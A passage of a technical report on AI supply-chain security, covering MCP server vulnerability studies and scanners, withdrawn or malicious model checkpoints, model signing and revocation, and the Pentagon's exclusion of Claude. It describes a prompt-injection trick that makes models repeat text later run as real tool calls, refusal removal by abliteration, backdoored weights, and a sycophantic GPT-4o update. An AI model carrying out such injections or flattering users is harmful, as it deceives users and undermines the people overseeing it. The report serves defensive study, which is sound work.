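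Ananto and colleagues have the clearest evidence that the bugs they report are real. Their software, ToFu, uses a language model to read the description each tool gives to models and select suitable checks from a fixed set of 74. ToFu then runs the tool with hostile input for 60 seconds and looks for results that the description rules out. For example, one tool was described as taking a screenshot of a web page. When ToFu gave it the address of a file on the server's own disk, it returned a picture of the file's contents.

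ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. Manual review removed 103 that were not vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, leaving 253. In 115 of these, a tool repeats hostile text in its output without making it safe, and another 58 let an attacker write misleading log entries. Both kinds are usually less serious than the 64 path traversals, seven request forgeries and three command injections. The finding that 43% of servers were affected covers only servers that the team could run. The team started with 1,404 suitable projects and excluded 1,131, most of which failed to build or start, or needed an account or another service.

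Ananto and colleagues also showed why a tool shouldn't trust input just because it comes from the model. They wrote text in the format of a tool call and asked the model to repeat it. The orchestration code then ran the repeated text as a real call, with arguments they had chosen. This worked in all six agent frameworks they tested.

Of the five studies, only Padilla's tested live servers on the internet. He found 640 and ran full tests on 414. His most quoted result is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard login system, but some of these used API keys or fixed access tokens instead. A better measure of open access is that 106 of 464 servers (23%) in one of his scans let anyone use their tools without credentials.

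Some of Padilla's confirmed cases rest on indirect evidence because he avoided reading private data. In one, he asked a server to contact the internal address where Amazon's cloud service provides credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere. The delay suggests the server tried to connect, but the connection may have timed out, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained the credentials.

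These servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. A server that disappears after a report may have been fixed, or it may return at another address with the same flaw.

A CVE lookup almost certainly misses the great majority of flaws that a determined tester could find in MCP servers. Zha and colleagues tried to reproduce the reports for a random sample of 100 servers, 1% of those they had collected, and confirmed 124. Shi and colleagues found only 35 CVEs for all open-source MCP servers. The comparison is rough because the two teams covered different periods, and because people may not request CVEs for servers with hardly any users (the median server in the registry has one star on GitHub).

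### Popularity and verification badges

TrendAI found that neither GitHub stars nor a "verified" badge helped much in judging a server without inspecting its code. The average number of problems per server barely changed with the number of stars, and verified servers averaged nearly as many problems as unverified ones. Some directories inspect the code before awarding a badge, while others only confirm who owns the server or look at how popular it is.

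TrendAI's comparison of popular and obscure servers appears to average only over servers that had problems. If so, it shows that affected popular servers have about as many problems as affected obscure ones, but not whether a popular server is less likely to have any.

In Kraishan's data, popularity is a better sign of a safe server than his conclusion suggests. Among the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had a high-severity match, compared with 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth. After adjusting for the amount of code, age and other factors, the odds of a match for a server with 1,000 stars were about a fifth of those for a server with none. Kraishan calls this weak protection because popular servers tend to have more code, which raises the odds, and because there was almost no overall correlation between stars and matches. Stars may therefore help a team choose between two similar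 servers, but a 7.5% match rate is far too high for the team to skip checking popular servers for vulnerabilities.

### How maintainers respond

Maintainers fixed 41 of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues tracked, taking an average of 37 days from the first public report. They replied to nine other reports without fixing the problem and did not respond to three. The unfixed vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended.

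Four of the 41 fixes were incomplete. For instance, Markdownify's maintainers added a check that rejects private network addresses, but a user soon pointed out that attackers could bypass it. A scanner will treat a release with an incomplete fix as safe until somebody publishes another advisory.

Some developers Padilla contacted fixed their servers within a day, some did not reply for weeks, and others had abandoned projects whose servers were still running. When he published, 19 of his 68 advisories were public. The other 49 were under a 90-day embargo to give maintainers time to respond, so a lookup during that period would not have found them.

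For flaws without a fix, Shi and colleagues tried adding warnings to the tool descriptions. They attacked an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 792 malicious prompts. The attacks succeeded in 57% of attempts without warnings and 7% with them. When the model also had to review each planned call, the rate fell to 0.04%. Without the review step, even warnings about the wrong type of flaw cut the success rate to 10%, so much of the benefit may come from making the model generally more cautious. The method is a stopgap until the team can fix or remove the server, because the flaw remains in the code and an attacker who knows about the warnings could design prompts to overcome them.

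### What MCP scanners detect

An MCP scanner looks for flaws in a server itself, so it can find problems that no database lists. What it can find depends on what it examines:

- Description scanners read tool names and descriptions. They look for hidden instructions to the model and for powerful tools, such as those that run commands.
- Code scanners search the source code for dangerous operations and trace whether outside input can reach them.
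- Dynamic scanners run the server, send it hostile input and observe what happens.

Zha and colleagues compared five tools on the same 100 servers. They counted a report as confirmed only if they could reproduce the problem on an isolated machine.

| Tool | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
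| Cisco's MCP scanner, code analysis only | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own tool | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The shares may be somewhat too low, because the researchers could not test some reports without an account or a storage service and counted these as unconfirmed. They also compared their own tool with its competitors, though they applied the same standard to all five tools.

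SCAN-MCP misses many real flaws, even though a high share of its reports are confirmed. It missed 43 of the 70 confirmed flaws that Tencent's tool reported. SCAN-MCP filters out reports with weak evidence. With these filters turned off, it found 44 more real flaws, but only 32% of its reports were correct. A team with time to investigate might prefer the longer, unfiltered list, but blocking deployments automatically requires the shorter one.

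Accuracy also depends on the type of flaw. Kraishan checked 42 of his scanner's reports in each of seven categories. Of the reports about dependencies not pinned to a specific version, 93% were correct, because the scanner can recognise this flaw from a single line of text. Only 17% of the command injection reports were correct, because a text pattern cannot show whether outside input reaches the command. This kind of scanner is therefore least reliable on the most common type of vulnerability, since command injection makes up half of those that Shi and colleagues collected.

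His scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions in any of the 14,353 servers. This offers limited reassurance, because the scanner extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories and searched for known wordings, which an attacker can avoid.

Different scanners often flag different servers. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu and five other scanners on their 273 servers, and 206 were flagged by at least one scanner. Requiring a clean result from all six would therefore block about three-quarters of the servers. Some of the disagreement is over whether to flag a tool for doing what it is meant to do. One server's tool exists to run scripts on a Mac, and a scanner called VIPER-MCP reported an exploit after using it to read a system file. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the tool's description says that it runs scripts. The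 company would still have to decide whether its agent needs such a tool.

Repeated scans can also differ. In three runs with the same settings, ToFu reported between 427 and 436 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. If an alert disappears after an upgrade, the team should repeat the exact input that triggered it before assuming the new release fixed the bug.

The example company can use all three types of scanner on mcp-server-git. It should run dynamic tests on an isolated machine, because four of the servers that Ananto and colleagues tested affected the computer running the tests, and one deleted files outside its own folder. For the ticketing server, the company can scan only the tool descriptions, unless the vendor lets it send hostile requests to the live service.

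## Withdrawn and unsafe model checkpoints

The example agent's ticket classifier has no release number that a scanner could compare with a range of affected versions, and probably nobody will ever publish a CVE for it. It can still become unfit for use, for example if its producer withdraws it or a researcher finds malicious code in its repository. The company therefore has to check whether each model has been withdrawn and whether its files are safe to load.

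### Who can withdraw a checkpoint

A revoked checkpoint is one that its producer, its host or the deploying organisation has withdrawn from use. None of them can delete copies of open weights that others have downloaded, so revoking open weights mostly means ending official distribution and warning users.

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew a checkpoint of VibeVoice, a family of text-to-speech models it had released the month before, after finding that people were using it in ways it had not intended. In its first notice, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the whole repository until it was confident that such use was no longer possible. The notice now in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) has the same date but mentions only the removal of the text-to-speech code. Neither version names a checkpoint, but the largest text-to-speech model, VibeVoice-Large, disappeared, and the word "Disabled"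 replaced its download link in the *VibeVoice-TTS* documentation. The smaller 1.5B model is still available, so a company can't tell from the name VibeVoice alone whether its checkpoint is affected.

A hosting site can remove a model that someone else uploaded. In May 2026, Hugging Face took down Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a fake copy of an OpenAI model. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, the repository's instructions told users to run a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were fake, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The Hacker News (2026) also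 reported that Hugging Face had disabled access. Removing the repository does not remove the malware from computers that have already run the script. HiddenLayer advises wiping those computers and replacing every password and token stored on them.

API providers can withdraw a model from all their customers at once. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and it made the model far too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Its tests before launch had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for this behaviour and went ahead. The name GPT-4o stayed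 the same throughout, so an inventory that recorded only "GPT-4o" could not have distinguished the withdrawn version from the one before it.

Most API withdrawals are routine retirements. A retirement is a reason to plan a replacement, but it is little evidence about safety. Microsoft publishes dated tables for models that it hosts. For the image model deci-decidiffusion-v1-0, the table gives 16 April 2026 as the deprecation date, after which customers could not create new deployments, and 31 July as the retirement date, after which requests return a 404 error. Finding the right table can take some effort, because Google keeps separate ones for its own models, open models and partners' models. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites them all.

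A withdrawal can also come without notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after a US export control directive ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying the directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts this kind of control with open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back after release.

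The deploying organisation can also ban its own staff from using a model. In February 2025, the Australian government told its departments and agencies to remove the products, apps and web services of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their systems. Such a ban applies to a supplier rather than a specific checkpoint, so somebody still has to decide whether it covers a model that another firm built from DeepSeek's weights.

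### Where withdrawals are recorded

As of December 2026, there appears to be no shared revocation list for checkpoints. Vulnerability databases do little to make up for this, mainly because the CVE programme attributes most AI flaws to the software around a model.

MITRE lists a CVE Program post of 18 February 2025 about assigning identifiers to AI-related vulnerabilities. CVE Board minutes describe a draft playbook from the programme's AI working group, which covers prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

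NVIDIA makes the fullest argument for this position. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model is a file of numbers that other software loads, so NVIDIA thinks a CVE for an individual model usually has the wrong scope. It compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through chosen queries. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker query it. NVIDIA argues that application developers must similarly design for a model's tendency to memorise data or to fail on hostile input.

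This works well when an application's developers can fix the problem, but not when a checkpoint has a planted backdoor, because the only dependable fix is to replace the weights and every application that uses them needs the same warning. NVIDIA limits its claim to "most cases", and a backdoored checkpoint may well be an exception. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, however, broke none of the three guarantees. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs for its own products, but its policy uses the same three guarantees.

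*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) called for a separate, global AI vulnerability database, on the grounds that CVE and the NVD suit fixed flaws in code and miss flaws that come from training data and model behaviour. In July 2026, more than 700 people registered for a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), but it was about using AI to find software bugs.

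The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to covering models. AVID divides its records into vulnerabilities, which are general failures, and reports, each of which is one measured example of a vulnerability. AVID-2022-V001, for instance, is about gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, and two reports measure the bias in different settings. However, that name doesn't identify one revision of the model's files. Many newer entries concern ordinary software. A run of 2026 reports consists of CVEs, including one for InvokeAI, an image-generation program that could run hostile code when it loaded a model file. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced a rebuilt version of the database for general-purpose AI and agents. A smaller project, ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models*, collects reports on specific models, partly so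 that users know what problems to expect.

Linking a report to an exact version would not be difficult. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws that includes the affected system versions. Researchers already record versions when they need to repeat an experiment. For example, *DistDNA* (2026) lists 115 checkpoints by owner, name and the first 12 characters of the commit. If a database required these details, a checker could match a finding to the copy it runs.

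Until then, the example company has to consult several places:

| Where to look | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's repository and announcements | A withdrawal, sometimes with a reason | Which checkpoint the notice covers |
| Download page for the pinned commit | Removal, restricted access, scanner warnings | Why a page has gone |
| Security companies' advisories | Malicious repositories and digests of their files | Anything the company did not investigate |
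| API provider's retirement tables and customer notices | Planned retirements and replacements | Sudden suspensions and unannounced updates |
| Vulnerability databases | Flaws in the software that loads the model | Most flaws in the weights |
| AVID | Reported failures of named models | The exact revision tested |
| The company's own list of banned models | Earlier internal decisions | Copies under other names |

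A program can request the pinned commit every day and raise an alert if it gets an error. Somebody still has to investigate, because the producer may have withdrawn the model, renamed it or made it private.

### How model signing works

A signature lets a company check that model files come from the producer it expects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software can use an ordinary long-term key, but by default it uses Sigstore, a free public service that links signatures to existing accounts. The process with Sigstore is as follows:

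1. The software computes a digest of each file in the model's folder and lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
2. The producer logs in with an existing account, such as an email address or the identity of an automated build system. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest with the temporary key, records the signature in a public log and discards the key.
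4. The producer publishes the signature file alongside the weights.
5. The company that downloads the model computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest. Its software then checks the signature, the certificate, and whether the log entry dates from the period when the certificate was valid.
6. Finally, the software compares the identity in the certificate with the one the company expects.

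If every check passes, the company knows that whoever controlled that account signed these exact files at about that time. The checks don't show how the producer trained the model or how the model behaves. Step 6 is also essential, because the people behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have produced a valid signature for their repository with their own account.

Withdrawing a model does not change the files, manifest, signature or log entry that the verifier examines. If Microsoft had signed VibeVoice-Large in August 2025, every exact copy would still pass today. The log's operators cannot remove the entry to signal the withdrawal, because they can only add to the log. It was designed this way because a log that people could edit would be poor evidence of what they had signed.

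Revoking the certificate doesn't help, because it expired within minutes of the signing. A producer that signs with a long-term key could revoke the key, but this would cast doubt on every other model signed with that key.

### What a revocation record would need

Other fields already have workable designs for revocation. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes one for a mobile phone network whose programs identify themselves to each other with numbered certificates. The operator sends every program a list of revoked numbers. Each program checks its own copy and rejects a revoked certificate without examining the rest of its proof. The equivalent for checkpoints would be to look up the digest in a revocation list before accepting a valid signature.

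*Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a more general design for statements of trust. A revocation identifies one earlier statement and its subject, and it works only if the same issuer made that statement. If this rule were applied to models, only Microsoft could revoke its signature on a model. Hugging Face could still publish its own warning about the same files, and each company could decide whose warnings to accept.

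A usable record for a checkpoint would need most of the following, little of which Microsoft published for VibeVoice-Large:

| Field | Why a checker needs it | What Microsoft published |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, confirmed by a signature | To reject false withdrawals | A notice in its own repository |
| Repository and commit | To match the inventory | The model's name, in the documentation |
| Digest of each weights file | To find copies under other names | Nothing in the notice |
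| Date | To identify past use that may need review | 5 September 2025 |
| Reason | To decide how urgent the finding is | Use outside the stated intent |
| Treatment of derived models | To decide about fine-tuned and converted copies | Nothing in the notice |
| Temporary or permanent | To know whether to wait or replace the model | Temporary in the first wording, omitted later |

In *Vouchsafe*, nobody can undo a revocation. That suits a backdoored checkpoint but not a temporary suspension like the one Microsoft first announced, so a revocation list for models would need a way to lift an entry. The list would also need an expiry date. Otherwise, an attacker who blocked updates could keep a revoked checkpoint in use indefinitely, because the agent would go on using its old copy of the list.

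### Files that run code when loaded

Some model files can run malicious code when they are loaded. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include function calls. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs commands on the computer with the same access as the program that loads it.

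The safetensors format removes this risk because its files contain a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and have no instruction for calling a function. PyTorch has also added a restricted mode for loading pickle files, `weights_only`, which accepts only a limited set of objects and has been on by default since version 2.6. Earlier versions had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even in this mode, so whether a checkpoint is safe to load can depend on the installed PyTorch version, which an ordinary package lookup can check.

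A single repository can contain both safetensors and pickle files. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a collection of copies of the VibeVoice models, stores the weights as safetensors, but the 25 preset voices for one model are pickle files that load only with `weights_only` turned off. A company that checked only the main weights files would wrongly conclude that the whole model was safe to load.

Safetensors also does not protect against scripts that come with a model. The malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter was in `loader.py`, outside the weights. Datasets can carry the same risk. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. A company should therefore turn off any option that runs code from a downloaded repository, or have somebody read the code first and pin the commit.

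Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and for leaked passwords and keys. For pickle files, it also lists the functions that the file would call and marks the suspicious ones, all without loading the file. The scanner identifies suspicious functions mostly by name, so it sometimes raises false alarms when legitimate models use unusual functions. Researchers have also repeatedly got malicious files past scanners of this kind.

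In *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that several scanners failed to identify known malicious models. Their tool analyses a library's source code to work out which functions a legitimate model needs, and blocks all others. It rejected all the malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Being unable to load the other fifth would be a nuisance for a company with many models, but it hardly matters for one ticket classifier, because the company can ask the supplier for safetensors files or convert the weights once on an isolated machine. Conversion produces a new digest, and the inventory should list both the original and the new one.

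HiddenLayer published the digests of the malicious files it found, so any company can compare them with the digests of its own files. HiddenLayer found six more malicious repositories under another account, with a `loader.py` that did almost the same thing but had a different digest, so checking for one digest would not have caught both versions.

### Models with their refusals removed

A checkpoint can also be unsafe because somebody has removed its safety training. A common method, abliteration, changes the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 such models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Most are openly labelled as such because that attracts users, so the difficulty for a component check is identifying the unlabelled ones.

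*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tests for abliteration by combining two measurements. One compares the model's internal activity on requests it should refuse with its activity on harmless ones. The other measures the traces that abliteration leaves in the weights. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen abliterated model scored higher than a randomly chosen intact one 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of abliterated models caught and the share of intact models passed, was 0.89 on model families the researchers had held back.

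These results are good enough for a first screening, but not for blocking deployments automatically. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 checkpoints are abliterated, and that the test correctly classifies 89% of both abliterated and intact models. It would catch about 18 of the 20 but also flag about 108 intact models, so only one flag in seven would be correct. The weight measurement tends to flag harmless low-rank edits, a popular form of fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model like the ticket classifier could easily trigger a false alarm. A flag would matter much less for that classifier, which only sorts tickets and never has to refuse anything, than for a downloaded model that planned the agent's actions.

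### Following a withdrawal into copies

A community account uploaded a copy of VibeVoice-Large on 4 September 2025, the day before the date on Microsoft's notice. AEmotion Studio's collection uses that copy, which is still under its original MIT licence. The account vibevoice offers the 7B model in a form that works with a popular software library, and gafiatulin's *VibeVoice CoreAI* provides a version for Apple computers. That version is quantised, meaning it stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

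The original file's digest finds only some of these copies:

| Type of copy | What changes | Does the original file's digest match? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Only the address | Yes |
| Quantised while loading | Only the weights in memory | Yes, for the file on disk |
| Quantised file | Precision of the stored weights | No |
| Conversion to another format | Layout of the file | No |
| Fine-tuned model | Some or all of the weights | No |
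| Adapter | Nothing in the original, which loads with a small extra file | Yes, for the original's part |
| Merged model | Weights combined from two or more models | No |

Even an exact copy of a model is hard to confirm once the original is gone. In late July 2026, Microsoft removed its Mage-Flow image models from Hugging Face, and the official pages began returning 404 errors, as 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* describes. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* provides a copy of one of the models that is meant to be identical, with a list of checksums, but the field for the original commit still contains placeholder text. The checksums can confirm that a download matches M-vdBerg's copy, but confirming that the copy matches the original requires digests of Microsoft's files recorded before the removal.

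For altered copies, the company has to rely mainly on what publishers declare. A Hugging Face page can name the base model and state whether the new one is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version, but the uploader fills this in and may leave it out. AEmotion Studio explains the origin of each model in its text but lists no base model in its structured metadata, so a program that read only the metadata would miss the connection to VibeVoice-Large. Names can help a little. One checkpoint in *DistDNA*'s list has a name beginning "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B", which suggests that it is a third party's version of a DeepSeek model that was itself built from Alibaba's Qwen.

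*DistDNA* belongs to a line of research that fingerprints models, identifying them by their output. This could eventually expose an undeclared copy, but a fingerprint can only match a model already in the collection, so somebody would have to record a checkpoint's fingerprint before its producer withdrew it.

The company can treat a model's ancestors like a package's transitive dependencies and look up each one, including every parent of a merged model. Whether an ancestor's problem also affects the derived model depends on the reason for the withdrawal. A malicious script affects the derived model only if that model's publisher copied the script. A backdoor in the weights may survive fine-tuning and quantisation, so the company should assume it has unless tests give good evidence otherwise. If the producer withdrew the ancestor because of its training data, the derived weights still reflect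 that data. A routine retirement usually does not affect copies the company runs itself.

In the example, the ticket classifier's page is still online, and its weights are in safetensors format with no signature. The page names the original developer's base model, but the link returns a 404 error. The company records a finding that the base model may have been withdrawn for an unknown reason, and writes to the developer and the fine-tuner. The classifier's digest still matches, but this does not clear the finding.

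### Reused names and the Hugging Face break-in

If a developer deletes an account on a model hub, another person may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. An agent that downloads its model by name would then fetch the new files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Hugging Face in 2025 and found that some cloud services still offered models from abandoned accounts. Pinning the commit would normally make the download fail, and checking the digests would catch any substituted file.

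Open-OSS/privacy-filter used a simpler trick, a name similar to openai/privacy-filter. Pinning a digest would not have protected anyone who chose the wrong repository, because they would have pinned that repository's digest.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised the possibility that an attacker had altered model files without changing their names. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company verified that its published packages and container images were clean, but for public models and datasets it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It announced no withdrawals of model files. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that findings like these are limited to what the investigators examined.

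A company that uses one of those models can check whether the weights have changed by downloading the same commit again and comparing its digests with the ones the company recorded earlier. If it recorded the classifier's digests in June, a match shows that the weights have not changed since before the break-in. If it first recorded them in August, a match shows only that the weights have not changed since August.

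## Rules about approved suppliers

The company also has to check each component against its own policy, "use only components from approved suppliers". A program cannot test this rule as written, because most of the agent's components have several organisations behind them and nobody has decided which of these must be on the approved list.

### Who counts as the supplier

An open-weight model can have a base-model producer, a fine-tuner, a site that hosts the files and a reseller that runs the model for paying customers. An MCP server can have an author, a publisher who controls the package's account, and an operator. In the example agent, the roles are as follows:

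| Component | Who wrote or trained it | Who publishes the copy | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration library | Open-source project | The project | The company |
| mcp-server-git | Anthropic and outside contributors | The MCP project | The company |
| Ticketing server | Ticketing vendor | Nobody | Ticketing vendor |
| Ticket classifier | Base-model developer, then the fine-tuner | The fine-tuner | The company |
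| Main model | Model provider | Nobody | Model provider |
| Support archive | Employees and authors of public posts | The company | The company |

An inventory does not necessarily distinguish a component's manufacturer from its distributor or repackager. In CycloneDX, the `supplier` field may name any of them, so a checker that reads only this field gets whichever organisation the inventory's author entered.

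Suppose the approved list includes the fine-tuner but not the developer of the base model. The company could write its rule in either of these versions:

```
Version 1 (direct supplier):
    pass if the organisation that publishes or operates
    the component is on the approved list

Version 2 (every producer):
    organisations = everyone who wrote, trained or altered the component,
                    plus any outside operator
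    pass if all of them are known and on the approved list
```

The classifier passes version 1, because the fine-tuner published it. It fails version 2, because the base-model developer is not on the list.

Version 1 suits a purchasing department, which deals with one firm per contract, but it does not cover the developer who did most of the training. Version 2 covers that developer but is impractical for packages, because an agent may have hundreds of transitive dependencies, many written by volunteers whom no purchasing department could vet. The example company therefore applies version 2 to models and hosted services and version 1 to the packages it chose itself. For transitive packages, it relies on vulnerability lookups. The classifier now has a second finding, an unapproved base-model developer, in addition to the possible withdrawal of the base model.

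Neither version treats the download site as a supplier. If the company approved Hugging Face as one, the approval would cover every repository there, including the fake OpenAI model that installed password-stealing malware.

Supplier names can also be inconsistent. The NVD lists the vendor of mcp-server-git as `lfprojects`, a name that comes from the Linux Foundation, which took over the MCP project from Anthropic in December 2025. A checker needs a table of such aliases, or it will treat one supplier as two.

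### The exclusion of Claude from US defence work

In 2026, the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which it had used since 2024, from its systems. In March of that year, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

The dispute was about contract terms. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could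 not do any business with the company.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, relying on two laws. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The new memo was almost identical but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A California judge's temporary block on one of the two designations took effect the same day.

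| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

The department's reasons come mostly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael objected to Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and to its ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. He also doubted that Anthropic would keep the software working, because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case, arguing that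 a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Each new model is a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

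Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the department had retaliated against protected speech, had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied section 3252. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael had emailed Anthropic about the contract: "I think we are very close here". Lin added that the department was still free to choose another vendor.

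The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. They accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but reasoned that it shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using old versions for ever. On free speech, they found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

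Judge Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now make a contractor a security risk. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised the same concern.

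The majority's point about new versions is technically sound, because a buyer that runs a fixed checkpoint is safe from the supplier's later changes only until it needs a newer one. But this is true of every model developer, so it does not explain why Anthropic in particular was a risk. Anthropic differed in refusing the contract term. No test of the model's files could have revealed that refusal, so a component check can identify such an exclusion only by using a maintained list.

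*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also relied on cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users. In the incident the department cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, while the military used a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions. A supplier rule treats both versions alike, although they behave differently.

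On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch. As of early December 2026, the FASCSA exclusion appears to still be in force.

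### What contractors had to find

Hegseth's announcement barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, but government lawyers later interpreted section 3252 much more narrowly in court, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The FASCSA contract clauses are narrower than the announcement but broader than the lawyers' interpretation.

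| Version of the ban | Claude used only for civilian customers | Claude used to write software for a defence contract | Another vendor's product that contains Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| Section 3252, as government lawyers read it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless Anthropic is a formal subcontractor |
| FASCSA clauses | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned if the contractor uses it to perform the contract |

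The second and third rows roughly match versions 1 and 2 of the example company's rule. The government looked for a direct contractual link to Anthropic under section 3252, whereas FASCSA required contractors to look for Anthropic's products wherever they came from.

In July, Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) described the forms that contractors were receiving. The longer ones asked about five things:

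- the contractor's own use of Anthropic's products, APIs or models
- anything it delivered that ran on Anthropic's technology
- use by its subcontractors and their vendors
- plans to adopt Anthropic's products later
- whether it could remove them completely, and by when

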